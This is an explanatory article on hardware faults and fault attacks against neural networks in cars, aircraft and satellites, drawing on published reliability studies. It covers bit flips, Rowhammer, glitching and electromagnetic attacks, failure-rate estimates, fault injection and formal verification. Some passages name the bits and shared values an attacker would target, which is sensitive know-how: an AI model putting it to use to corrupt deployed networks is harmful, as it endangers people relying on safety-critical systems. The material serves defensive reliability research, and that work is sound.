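# Hardware Faults and Fault Attacks on Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Industry

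## What hardware faults are and where they strike a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often millions, that engineers tune by training the network on examples. A hardware fault is a physical flaw or malfunction in the chip that stores those numbers or calculates with them. Such a fault can change the network's answer even when the input is good.

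*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical self-driving car. One flipped bit in the chip makes the car's neural network label a truck ahead as a bird, and the car may not brake in time. The example draws on simulations in which the researchers corrupted one value per run while image classifiers were working. The classifiers mislabeled trucks in many of those runs.

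### The calculation and the chip

Running a trained network on new inputs is called inference. The network works in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another, beginning with the pixels of an image. To produce a single number, the chip multiplies each input by a weight (a number fixed during training), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

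Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant also learned in training, and f is often ReLU, a function that replaces negative totals with zero. The result, a, is an activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer gives a score for each possible label, and the software downstream normally acts on the label with the highest score. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for vision in this literature, apply the same small group of weights across the whole image, so each weight enters many sums.

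A neural network's computation consists almost entirely of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Accelerators, the chips built for neural networks, contain hundreds or thousands of small processing units that do this in parallel. The original version of Eyeriss, the research accelerator that Li and colleagues used as their model, had 168 units. Data moves from main memory into a shared buffer on the chip, then into small buffers beside each unit, and finally into latches, the storage cells that hold a number during the arithmetic.

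| Place | What it holds | How far one wrong value can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Weights, plus inputs and activations awaiting use | A wrong weight enters every inference until something rewrites it |
| On-chip buffers | Weights, activations and partial sums in current use | Many sums, because the units reuse the stored value |
| Latches in the arithmetic units | The numbers in the present multiplication or addition | One sum at first, because the chip reads the value once |
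| Scheduler and other control logic | Which unit does what, and when | Possibly every calculation running in parallel |

Buffers exist because fetching the same weight repeatedly from main memory is slow and uses energy. Reusing a buffered weight makes an accelerator faster, but it also spreads any error in that weight to every calculation that uses it. Faults in control logic are even worse. On a graphics processor (GPU), one fault in the scheduler or in shared memory is likely to disturb all the calculations running at that moment, as Rech (2022) explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*. Rech compared this to the difference between one bad pixel, which a network will probably tolerate, and a whole patch of them.

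### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers separate the physical cause of a problem from its consequences, using the standard vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of a system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service. In the truck example, the particle or defect that disturbs the circuit is the fault, the wrong number in the buffer is the error, and the label "bird" is the network's failure. For the car as a whole, that label is still only an internal error, which a radar or a second camera might override.

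Many errors never reach the network's output. The chip may overwrite the bad value before using it, or multiply it by zero. ReLU sets a corrupted sum to zero if the corruption made it negative. Max-pooling layers in a vision network keep only the largest activation in each small area, so they discard a corrupted activation unless it is the largest.

Researchers once put a good deal of faith in this. Li, Hari and colleagues, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective on their 2017 work, recalled a general belief that networks largely tolerated soft errors, meaning temporary corruptions of data that leave the hardware undamaged. Part of the support for that belief came from experiments of a different kind. As Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, pointed out, accuracy declines gently when someone removes neurons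 or weights from a network, but a real fault does not remove a weight. It replaces the weight with another number, which may be far larger. (The same paper uses "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably, as much of this literature does, so a reader has to check which one a given percentage counts.)

### How long the corruption lasts

A transient fault is over almost at once, but its effect can last much longer, depending on where it lands. If it corrupts an activation, it affects only the current image, because the network computes new activations for the next one. But the chip reads stored weights during inference without rewriting them, so a flipped bit in a weight distorts every later prediction until someone reloads the model. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* that such flips can also accumulate.

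Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, saw both patterns in a commercial USB accelerator. After a single electromagnetic pulse, the stick sometimes lost a little accuracy and sometimes gave mostly wrong answers until the researchers reloaded the model. Some pulses made it hang, which is easy to notice. Pulses that arrived while the stick sat idle with a model loaded also caused lasting damage, so checking the model at loading time would have missed it. The chip has no published way to read back its internal state, so the researchers inferred the type of corruption from the outputs.

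Permanent faults remain after a reload because the circuit itself is flawed. The usual model is the stuck-at fault, a bit that always reads 0 or always reads 1. A stuck bit does no harm while it matches the correct value. Until a network's weights are rewritten, a weight bit stuck at the wrong value has the same effect as a flipped one, so experiments on stuck weights also provide some evidence about unrepaired flips.

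A permanent fault can also cause errors only some of the time. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) simulated a processor with one control signal stuck and ran the same multiplication twice in a row. The first run used a zero in place of one operand and gave a wrong product. By the second run the right operand had arrived, so the product was correct. A defect like this can easily pass a short factory test.

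### Natural causes

Most research on soft errors concerns those caused by particles. Cosmic rays striking the upper atmosphere set off showers of neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron has no electric charge and cannot disturb a circuit directly, but when it hits an atomic nucleus in the chip, the collision can release charged fragments that free electrons along their path. If a storage cell collects enough of that charge, its bit flips, which is called a single-event upset. Alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging can also flip bits, without the intermediate collision. Altitude does not affect upsets caused by packaging, but it greatly increases those caused by neutrons, so upset rates in aircraft can be several hundred times those at sea level.

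Voltage dips, heat and ageing can cause faults by disrupting a chip's timing. The chip's clock allows each signal a fixed interval to reach its destination. A dip in the supply voltage slows the transistors, and heat changes their speed too, so a signal may arrive late and a latch may store the wrong value. Years of electrical stress also gradually slow the transistors. Designers leave margins of voltage and speed to absorb these effects, but a neural network accelerator under heavy load in a hot enclosure uses up some of that margin.

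Manufacturing defects are the remaining large group, and they are more common than the industry assumed. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimated that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres had passed factory tests with a defect that silently produces wrong results. Some of these chips are faulty from the first day, while others are weak and begin to fail within weeks or months, much too early for ordinary ageing to be the cause. Cars and factory robots use different chips under different conditions, so the figure does not apply to them directly, but it is a reason to doubt that a chip is sound because it passed its tests.

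### Deliberate causes

An attacker can corrupt bits on purpose, sometimes by crude means. Avižienis and colleagues gave the example of heating a memory chip with a hairdryer until the resulting errors let the attacker bypass its security. The methods in the research literature are more controlled.

Rowhammer corrupts data in main memory, which stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away and must be refreshed at regular intervals. Rapid, repeated access to one row of cells disturbs the rows beside it, and a neighbouring bit can lose its value before the next refresh. An attacker can do this through software, without physical contact with the machine, and *BarkBeetle* (2025) notes that the attack can be triggered remotely.

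Glitching interferes with a chip's timing. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage at a chosen moment, which slows signals. A clock glitch inserts an extra pulse between two normal ones, so the next step begins before the previous one has finished. According to *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026), clock glitches have more predictable effects but are harder to carry out, because the attacker has to reach the chip's clock network. Some voltage attacks use software instead of physical tampering. The same paper mentions earlier work that caused faults in graphics processors through dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, the power-saving feature that lets software adjust a chip's voltage and speed.

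In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker holds a small coil close to the chip and sends a short, strong pulse through it, which induces stray currents in the chip's wiring. The pulse affects a fairly wide area. Kučerák and colleagues used coils of 1 and 4 millimetres on a chip about 8 millimetres square, and the larger one disturbed a substantial part of the surface. A laser is much more precise. Its light frees charge in the silicon much as a particle strike does, but at a spot the attacker chooses.

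Because accidents and attacks cause similar immediate damage, some studies, such as *AFarePart* (2025), use one set of simulated faults for both. This is reasonable for modeling the physics of one flipped bit, but it helps little in estimating which bits are likely to flip, because cosmic rays strike at random while an attacker can look for the bits that matter most.

### Rates, codes and silent errors

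Engineers express fault rates in FIT, for "failures in time": one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. To estimate the rate for an accelerator, Li and colleagues added up a product for each component:

FIT = Σ (raw upset rate per bit × number of bits × probability that an upset causes a wrong output)

For a modern 16-nanometre chip, they estimate a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, extrapolating from measurements on an older manufacturing process. Their scaled-up Eyeriss has a shared buffer of 784 kilobytes, a little over 6 megabits, which gives roughly 125 FIT before the last factor is applied. At that rate, a single buffer would have one flipped bit in about 900 years. A million cars with one such buffer each, all running, would have about three flips a day in total, most of which would have no effect.

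Defective chips produce errors at much higher rates. In processors already known to corrupt data silently, Mitra and colleagues measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks per chip. The tests were designed to exercise the hardware thoroughly, so ordinary software might have encountered fewer errors. But checks inserted into real training jobs on defective machine-learning accelerators gave a similar figure, 916,000.

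Stored data is commonly protected by an error-correcting code (ECC). The memory keeps a few extra bits with each block, calculated from the block's contents, and recalculates them on reading. A mismatch reveals an error, and its pattern shows which bit to restore. The usual version corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two. ECC does not catch errors made during computation. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory stores that product with a valid code. ECC also takes extra circuitry and power. Ruospo and colleagues observed that this overhead may be too great for cheap embedded devices, and that some designers justify leaving ECC out by citing the supposed natural resilience of neural networks. The ordinary commercial hardware in small satellites typically has no ECC, according to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026), although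 radiation is a much greater problem in orbit.

An error that gets past every check and reaches the output is a silent data corruption, or SDC. The program finishes normally, reports no problem and delivers a wrong result. For a payroll calculation, "wrong" means any difference from the fault-free output. That rule works badly for a network, whose scores can shift in the fifth decimal place without consequence, so researchers choose their own thresholds. Li and colleagues used four:

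- the top label changes (SDC-1);
- the new top label was not even among the original top five (SDC-5);
- the score of the top label moves by more than 10 per cent (SDC-10%);
- that score moves by more than 20 per cent (SDC-20%).

Ruospo and colleagues counted a fault as unsafe if the top label changed or if its score moved by more than 5 per cent, a looser test that will catch more cases in the same network. For object detection, Rech treats a box drawn slightly off its object as tolerable and a missed or phantom object as a critical error, which is closer to what a driver cares about. All these definitions compare the faulty run with a fault-free run of the same network, not with the correct answer, so a fault that happened to correct the healthy network's mistake would still count as a corruption.

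### Why inference, and why not the input

Faults can also strike during training, as the Google figures show. Safety research concentrates on inference because a network is trained once and then runs continually for years on hardware in the field. Developers can test a finished network before they release it, but nobody checks each prediction before a car responds to it. Rech gave 40 frames per second as the minimum for object detection in a moving car, which leaves 25 milliseconds per frame and little time to calculate everything twice. In *Improving AI reliability for space and safety-critical applications*, Oliver (2024) reported from the British neutron facility where researchers test such hardware that the only devices fast enough are commercial chips not designed for safety-critical use.

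Fault attacks are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which have a far larger literature. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network produce the wrong output while the hardware works as intended. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024), a systematic review of research on hardware faults, therefore groups adversarial attacks with problems in the input data and excludes them. Suppose a car's network classifies a stop sign as a yield sign. In an adversarial attack, someone might have put a few stickers on the sign, which could cause the same error in any car running the same network. In a fault attack, the sign is unaltered and the camera image is correct, but a number in that one car's computer is wrong, so inspecting the image would not reveal the fault.

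## How one flipped bit can change a prediction

The error a bit flip causes in a number depends on the number's format and on which bit flipped. The number may change by less than a thousandth of its value, but in the worst case it grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

### Bit positions and number formats

Floating-point formats split a number into a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, set out the common layouts. The 16-bit version has one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten mantissa bits m, and its value is

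x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The 32-bit format has eight exponent bits and subtracts 127 instead of 15. There the same flip changes the stored exponent of 0.5 from 126 to 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

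*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much error a flip in each part of a number can cause. It uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight-bit exponent as the 32-bit one, so the same flip turns 0.5 into the same enormous number. Flipping the sign bit causes an error of twice the original value, and flipping a mantissa bit causes an error of at most half of it. Flipping the exponent bit in position p, counting from zero, multiplies the number by 2^(2^p) if the bit changes from 0 to 1, and divides it by the same factor if the bit changes from 1 to 0. Division moves the number towards zero, so the error can never be larger than the number itself.

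For most numbers in a network, this leaves one dangerous bit, the top exponent bit. It is 0 in any number smaller than 2 in size, so flipping it makes the number much larger. In the 32-bit format, the next three exponent bits are all 1 for any number between about 0.00003 and 2 in size, so flipping one of them only shrinks the number. Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024) note in *DeepVigor+* that trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1. Activations are often larger. For those from 1 up to 2, flipping the top exponent bit sets every exponent bit to 1, which the format reserves for special values. As a result, 1.0 becomes infinity, and 1.5 becomes "not a number", which spreads to every sum it enters.

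A bit flip has a more limited effect on weights stored as integers. In an 8-bit signed integer, the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes a weight of 3, stored as 00000011, to 10000011, or −125. This change of 128 is the largest a single flip can cause. To recover the real weight, the software multiplies the integer by a step size, usually chosen so that the largest weight in the layer fills the available range. With that choice, one flip changes a weight by at most roughly the size of the layer's largest weight.

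However, a quantized network also contains wider numbers. Ko and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as 8-bit weights and activations with 32-bit totals, and the biases are commonly 32-bit integers too. If the second-highest bit of a bias of 1,000 flips, the bias becomes 1,073,742,824. If each unit stands for 0.0001, the flip changes the bias from 0.1 to about 107,000.

The step size is another weak point, because it is normally a floating-point number that a whole layer shares. Many schemes also have a shared zero-point, an integer offset. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated the chance that a random flip hits one of these shared values. For a layer of 100,000 8-bit weights with a 32-bit step size and an 8-bit zero-point, their formula gives about 1 in 20,000. Such a flip would distort every weight in the layer. Random faults will rarely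 hit these values, but an attacker who knows the memory layout can target them.

### The truck becomes a bird

Suppose an image classifier gives "truck" a score of 4.1 and "bird" a score of 1.2. One of the activations that feed "bird" is 0.5, with a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 0.15 to the score. The chip stores this activation in 16-bit floating point, and a particle strike flips its top exponent bit. The activation becomes 32,768 and its contribution becomes 9,830.4. This raises the "bird" score to about 9,831, so the classifier predicts "bird" instead of "truck".

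Other flips in the same activation do far less:

| Bit that flips | Activation becomes | Score for "bird" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | 0.90 | truck |
| Exponent, highest | 32,768 | 9,831 | bird |
| Exponent, second | 0.002 | 1.05 | truck |
| Exponent, third | 0.031 | 1.06 | truck |
| Exponent, fourth | 0.125 | 1.09 | truck |
| Exponent, lowest | 1.0 | 1.35 | truck |
| Mantissa, highest | 0.75 | 1.28 | truck |
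| Mantissa, lowest | 0.5005 | 1.2001 | truck |

Flipping any of the eight remaining mantissa bits has an effect between those in the last two rows. "Bird" has to gain more than 2.9 to become the prediction, and only one of the 16 possible flips raises it that much.

The example is simplified because the activation feeds only "bird". In a real final layer it would feed every label, each with its own weight, and after such a flip the label with the largest weight would win. If the weight for "truck" were 0.4, the score for "truck" would rise by about 13,107 and the prediction would stay the same, although the scores would be absurd.

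### How errors disappear

The gap between the top two scores largely determines how many flips matter. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025), a paper about rounding differences on graphics processors, uses an example with scores of 2.31, 2.29 and 2.10, where the top two differ by only 0.02. If the activation of 0.5 fed the runner-up there, again with a weight of 0.3, four of its 16 bits, including the two highest mantissa bits, could change the label instead of one. Ordinary rounding differences are still too small to do this often, and they never changed the top choice in the paper's trials.

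Flips in low-order bits are harmless in most other circumstances. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by one step, while flipping the highest changes it by 128. *AFarePart* concentrates its simulated faults on the least significant bits of quantized weights, where flips are least likely to change a network's prediction, so its results may make a network look safer than it is.

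ReLU outputs many zeros, and an error in a weight has no effect when that weight is multiplied by zero. If the error is in the sum that ReLU receives, ReLU helps only when the error is negative. For example, if the sum should be 0.5 but falls to −9,000, ReLU passes zero to the next layer, an error of only 0.5. Bacellar and colleagues point out that ReLU does not reduce a large positive error. A function that levels off, such as the sigmoid, would cap the error because its output cannot exceed a fixed maximum, which is 1 for the sigmoid.

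Max-pooling is similarly one-sided because it passes on only the largest value in each group. In a group of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a flip that raises 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't change the output, but a flip that raises 0.2 to about 13,000 changes the output from 0.9 to about 13,000. Average pooling dilutes errors, but a large error can still have a large effect. Averaging a value of 32,768 with 48 small ones gives about 669.

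Normalization layers, which rescale activations, can shrink these large values. Li and colleagues found that in AlexNet and CaffeNet, two early image classifiers, faults in the first layers changed the label less often than faults in later ones. They attribute this to local response normalization, which greatly reduces very large values by dividing each activation by a quantity that grows with that activation and its neighbours. In NiN, a network without such layers, faults in early and late layers changed the label at similar rates.

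This may not carry over to transformers, the networks behind large language models. Each transformer layer adds its input back to its output through a residual connection, so a corrupted value can bypass the layer. Ko and colleagues suggest that normalization then helps the value persist, and that attention, which mixes information between words, spreads it further. They think this is the likely reason language models are more fragile than image classifiers.

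Bacellar and colleagues model the effect of depth by assuming that every layer multiplies the squared error it receives by λ². The error from an early fault fades if λ is below 1 and grows exponentially with the number of layers if λ is above 1. In real networks λ varies from layer to layer, so the model explains why depth can help or harm but cannot predict which will happen in a given network.

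### One wrong answer or a long run of them

A corrupted activation makes the model mistake the truck for a bird in one frame, whereas a corrupted weight lasts until someone reloads the model. If the particle hits the weight of 0.3 instead, the same flip multiplies it by 65,536, to about 19,700. In every later image, even an activation of 0.02 adds nearly 400 to the score for "bird". The fault is harmless only for images in which the activation is zero or extremely small.

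In a convolutional layer, a bad weight also does more damage within a single image than a bad activation. One flipped bit in a weight corrupts an entire output channel, the full grid of activations that one set of weights produces. Ahmadilivani and colleagues use this distinction, modeling a weight fault as an error in a whole channel and an activation fault as an error in a single neuron. The single-neuron assumption suits a fault in an arithmetic unit, but it is too mild for a fault in a shared buffer, from which many units may read the same wrong activation.

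### From a probability to a failure rate

Engineers can also use the FIT formula that Li and colleagues applied to their accelerator to estimate how often faults would change the output, counting only storage that no error-correcting code protects. For example, assume that a memory has 20 Mbit of unprotected storage, a raw rate of 500 FIT per Mbit, and a probability of 0.003 that a fault changes the output. It would have about one bit flip per 100,000 hours, or 11 years of continuous running, and roughly one flip in 333 would change the output. The resulting rate is 20 × 500 × 0.003 = 30 FIT, or one wrong output per 33 million hours. A million cars with one such memory each, driven for an hour a day, would together produce about 11 wrong outputs a year.

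According to Li and colleagues, the strictest level of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, requires the whole chip to stay below 10 FIT from soft errors. The memory in the example alone has three times that rate. Protecting 14 of its 20 Mbit with a code that caught every error would lower its rate to 9 FIT, leaving less than 1 FIT for the rest of the chip.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values. The raw rate of 500 is much higher than Li and colleagues' estimate of 20.49, at which the same memory would contribute only 1.2 FIT. The probability is also uncertain. The numerical estimates that Li and colleagues collected from fault-injection studies range from about 0.0009 to 0.016, which would give between 9 and 162 FIT in this example.

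The formula also treats all faults that change the output as equal. A flipped activation that corrupts the output for one frame counts the same as a flipped weight that corrupts it for every frame in the rest of a journey. For weights, the probability is likely to be too low if researchers measured it with one image per fault, because a car's camera supplies thousands of images while the same bit remains wrong, and a flip that does not change the first label may change a later one.

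### Estimating vulnerability by analysis

The probability is the hardest part of the formula to obtain. Testing every possible flip in the weights of ResNet-34, a mid-sized image classifier, would mean running the network about 680 million times for a single set of images. Most researchers test a random sample of flips instead, but analysis can replace some of this testing.

Bacellar and colleagues derived formulas that require no runs at all. If every bit of a neuron's B-bit integer weights flips independently with a small probability p, the expected squared error in the neuron's total is approximately

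p × (4^B − 1)/3 × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

where the x's are the inputs. The middle factor is 21,845 for 8-bit weights and 85 for 4-bit weights, and the researchers conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient. The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because those factors count in steps. If 4-bit weights have to cover the same range as 8-bit ones, their steps are about 18 times as large. Converted into real units, the expected squared error is then about 28 per cent *higher* for 4-bit weights. The case for integers over floating point is much stronger, since no integer flip can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸. The formula also describes the average size of an error and leaves open whether the label changes. And it assumes independent flips, whereas a failure in a memory's wiring can corrupt many neighbouring bits together, as Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge.

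DeepVigor+, the method of Ahmadilivani and colleagues, estimates how often the label changes, using a calculation much like the one in the table above. For a chosen neuron, the software first calculates the error that each single-bit flip in the neuron's inputs would add to its output, and groups these errors by size into powers of two. It then looks for the smallest positive and the smallest negative error that would change the network's label for a given image. It starts by adding 1 to the neuron's output and running the rest of the network, then tries larger or smaller powers of two depending on the result. The share of errors beyond these two thresholds is the neuron's vulnerability factor. In the truck example, the upper threshold is a gain of 2.9, one flip in 16 exceeds it, and the factor is 6.25 per cent.

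The saving comes from looking for thresholds instead of testing flips one by one. Finding them took about six runs per neuron on average, and for weights the software needs only one pair of thresholds per channel. For ResNet-34, this reduced the 680 million weight tests to about 43,000 runs. The activations still needed 29 million, and the full analysis took 18.5 days on a powerful graphics processor. A faster version examines a random tenth of the channels and a few neurons in each, and finishes in 46 minutes. (It is therefore a sampling method as well, though a far more economical one than injecting random faults.)

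Across six image classifiers, the estimated chance that a random bit flip changes the label ranged from 1.19 per cent for VGG-16 to 2.76 per cent for MobileNetV2. These estimates are plausible because the networks used 32-bit floating point. If one bit in each 32-bit number were dangerous, 3.1 per cent of random flips would change the label without any masking.

The accuracy is harder to judge. Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested every weight flip in 15 per cent of the channels and compared the results with their estimates. The average difference was between 0.8 and 1 percentage point, which they regard as acceptable. But the quantity they are estimating is only 1 to 3 per cent, so for an individual channel the error may be nearly as large as the quantity itself. Some of the difference comes from rounding to powers of two, and some from treating every very large error as fatal, when a few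 are not. Errors in different channels may partly cancel out in the total. The method is probably good enough to compare networks or find their weakest layers, but a safety engineer who needs to know whether a chip produces 8 FIT or 12 would want something more exact. The method also covers only single flips in convolutional layers, and Ahmadilivani and colleagues leave integer formats as an extension.

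### Proving that no single flip matters

An estimate of 1 per cent does not show which flips are harmful. Formal verification can identify them by mathematical proof, covering every flip of a specified kind and every input in a specified region. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BFAVerifier, the first tool to do this for quantized networks.

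Their smallest example shows why integer weights still need checking. A network with 4-bit weights gives its two labels scores of 0 and −0.14, so the network chooses the first label. One weight in the last layer is −1, stored as 1111. If its sign bit flips, the weight becomes 0111, or 7. The second score then rises to 1, and the network chooses the second label instead.

BFAVerifier checks the parameters (weights and biases) one at a time. For each one, it finds the range of values that the permitted flips could produce, splits the range into a negative and a positive part, and calculates bounds on the network's final scores for each part. Suppose the weight of 0.3 in the truck example is stored as the 8-bit integer 30, with a step size of 0.01. One flip can change it to −98 or to one of several values between 14 and 94. With an activation of 0.5, the score for "bird" must then lie between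 0.56 and 1.52. Even the upper bound is far below 4.1, so the software has proved that this weight is safe for this image without trying each flip separately.

In deeper networks the bounds become loose, because the software has to approximate ReLU in a way that may overstate the possible error but never understates it. If the bounds are too loose to prove a parameter safe, the software splits the range in half and tries again. Anything still unproved goes to a second stage, which writes the whole problem as exact equations and inequalities for a standard optimization solver. Unless it runs out of time, the solver either proves that no permitted flip changes the outcome or finds one that does.

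The most relevant results concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses small networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions and chose 55 combinations of network and safety property that held without faults. They then allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in any one parameter, giving 165 cases. BFAVerifier proved only 14 cases safe, found bit flips that violated the property in 133, and reached the one-hour limit in 18. For every property tested, at least 98 per cent of the parameters were safe on average, but flipping bits in just one of the others can violate the property.

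Larger networks did better on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but size does not reliably predict safety. For networks with three or five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the tool proved 612 of 720 cases safe, found a harmful flip in 20 and timed out on 88. Among smaller 8-bit networks with a single flip allowed, one with five layers of 30 neurons was safe on all 20 test images, while one with five layers of 50 was vulnerable on all 20.

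The location of the weak parameters also varies. Zhang and colleagues found more of them in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks but in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that the first layers were the most vulnerable in ResNet-18, whereas the later layers were more vulnerable in AlexNet. A designer who wants to protect only part of a network therefore has to analyse that particular network.

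The largest network that BFAVerifier checked in full has about 130,000 parameters, and ResNet-34 has more than 160 times as many weights. Zhang and colleagues also ran the first stage on a network of 6 million parameters, but only for a random selection of them. The method could in principle handle convolutional networks, but its bounds would be looser because one weight appears in so many sums. They did not attempt floating-point networks because, they argue, an attacker can almost always break one by flipping an exponent bit.

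Even a complete proof covers only the faults it assumes, which here are bit flips within one stored weight or bias, with biases stored in as few bits as the weights. It does not cover wrong activations, faults in 32-bit biases, corrupted step sizes, or flips in two parameters at once. Extending the proof to pairs of parameters would be very difficult, since a network with 130,000 parameters has more than 8 billion pairs.

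## Random faults injected in software and simulated hardware

Most published figures for how often a fault changes a network's answer come from fault injection. Researchers corrupt a value on purpose while the network runs, then check the output. The simplest version needs only an ordinary computer.

### How an injection experiment works

Researchers first run the network on an input without any fault, which is called the golden run, and save the output as a reference. They then repeat the run on the same input while software flips one random bit, and compare the two outputs. If the outputs match, the fault was masked. If they differ by the study's criterion and nothing raised an alarm, the run counts as a silent data corruption. If the program crashes or hangs, the run counts as a detected error, which is still a failure but a visible one. The researchers repeat this thousands of times with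 a new random bit each time.

Researchers usually inject one fault per run because soft errors are so rare that two are very unlikely to occur during the same camera frame.

The result is a proportion with an ordinary sampling error. If k of N runs go wrong, the estimate is p = k/N, and its 95 per cent margin is roughly

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

If 30 of 3,000 fault-injection runs corrupt the output, the estimated corruption rate is 1 per cent, plus or minus 0.36 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Narrowing that margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 runs. Even if none of the 3,000 runs corrupts the output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent.

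Random sampling measures an average failure rate and tends to miss the few bits that cause the failures. Li and colleagues describe a follow-up tool, BinFI, that looks for those bits directly. It uses binary search to find the boundary between harmless and harmful bits, on the assumption that a larger error does at least as much harm as a smaller one. BinFI found 99.56 per cent of the safety-critical bits, and 99.63 per cent of the bits it flagged were critical.

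Researchers also choose where to inject the fault. Application-level tools alter weights and activations in the network's software. Instruction-level tools flip bits in the registers of a real graphics processor as it runs the program. Simulators model the chip's internal components cycle by cycle, but *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can be orders of magnitude slower than running the real chip. Manufacturers also rarely publish the internal design of recent processors, so the simulators mostly cover old ones.

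### Four image classifiers and six number formats

Much of the later work builds on the 2017 study by Li and colleagues. They tested four image classifiers: ConvNet, a small network with ten possible labels, and AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, with 1,000 each. They ran the networks in a simulator and matched each line of its code to a hardware component, so that corrupting a value in the program simulated a bit flip in a particular latch or buffer. They injected 3,000 faults per component, one per run. They did not inject faults into main memory, control logic or the host processor.

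They used six number formats: floating point with 64, 32 and 16 bits, and three fixed-point formats. A fixed-point number is stored as an integer, and the designer chooses in advance how many of its bits hold the whole part and how many hold the fraction.

The choice of format mattered more than the choice of network. In AlexNet, a flip in a latch changed the top label in 7.19 per cent of runs with a "wide" 32-bit fixed-point format, which has 21 bits for the whole part and 10 for the fraction. With a "narrow" 32-bit format, which has 5 and 26, the figure was about 240 times lower, or 0.03 per cent. Ordinary 32-bit floating point came in between, at 0.38 per cent. (The later retrospective puts the contrast at 260 times and calls both formats floating point, with exponents of 21 and 5 bits. That looks like a slip, since the 2017 paper defines both as fixed-point.)

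This is because the wide format can hold numbers up to about two million and the narrow one only up to 32, so a flip in the narrow format cannot produce a very large error. In CaffeNet, flipping the 30th bit changed the label 26.65 per cent of the time in the wide format and 0.22 per cent of the time in the narrow one. Li and colleagues advise designers to choose a format with just enough range. But the narrow format may have too little. Fault-free activations in AlexNet's first layer run from about −692 to 663, so a format that stops at 32 would clip correct values too. The experiment could not detect any accuracy lost this way because it compared each faulty run with a fault-free run in the same format.

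In the floating-point formats, the harmful flips were in the high-order exponent bits, mostly from 0 to 1, as expected from the arithmetic in the previous section. Larger errors were more likely to be harmful. In AlexNet with 16-bit numbers, 80 per cent of the corrupted activations that led to a wrong label lay outside the range the layer produces without faults, compared with 9.67 per cent of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues then built a detector based on this difference.

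Faults in AlexNet's later layers changed the label more often than faults in its earlier layers, even though early faults were more likely to affect the last layer's values. Faults in the first layer altered those values 19.38 per cent of the time, against 1.63 per cent for faults in the fifth. Later faults changed the label more often because AlexNet's normalization shrinks early errors, and the size of the wrong values matters more than their number. The last layers of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet are also fully connected, so every activation feeds every output and a fault there affects the scores almost directly.

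The choice of SDC criterion made little difference for the networks with 1,000 labels. When the top label changed, the new one was usually outside the original top five, and the top score usually moved by more than 20 per cent. The choice mattered more for ConvNet, which has ten labels. Its new top label mostly came from the original top five, while its scores moved much more often than those of the larger networks. An SDC percentage for a small network therefore means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used.

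Faults in the latches alone gave a calculated failure rate of between 0.002 and 2.45 FIT, which is within the limit of 10 FIT for the whole chip. But some of the buffers could raise the accelerator's total more than a hundredfold, because of their size and the reuse of stored values. Without protection, the accelerator could exceed the limit by orders of magnitude.

### Two readings of the same numbers

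In their retrospective, Li and colleagues collected estimates from their own study and several that followed it:

| Network | Task | Number format | Where the fault struck | Chance that one fault changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | Photos, 1,000 labels | Floating point, 32-bit / 16-bit | Latches and buffers | 1.62% / 0.28% |
| AlexNet | Photos, 1,000 labels | Floating point, 32-bit / 16-bit | Latches and buffers | 0.38% / 0.32% |
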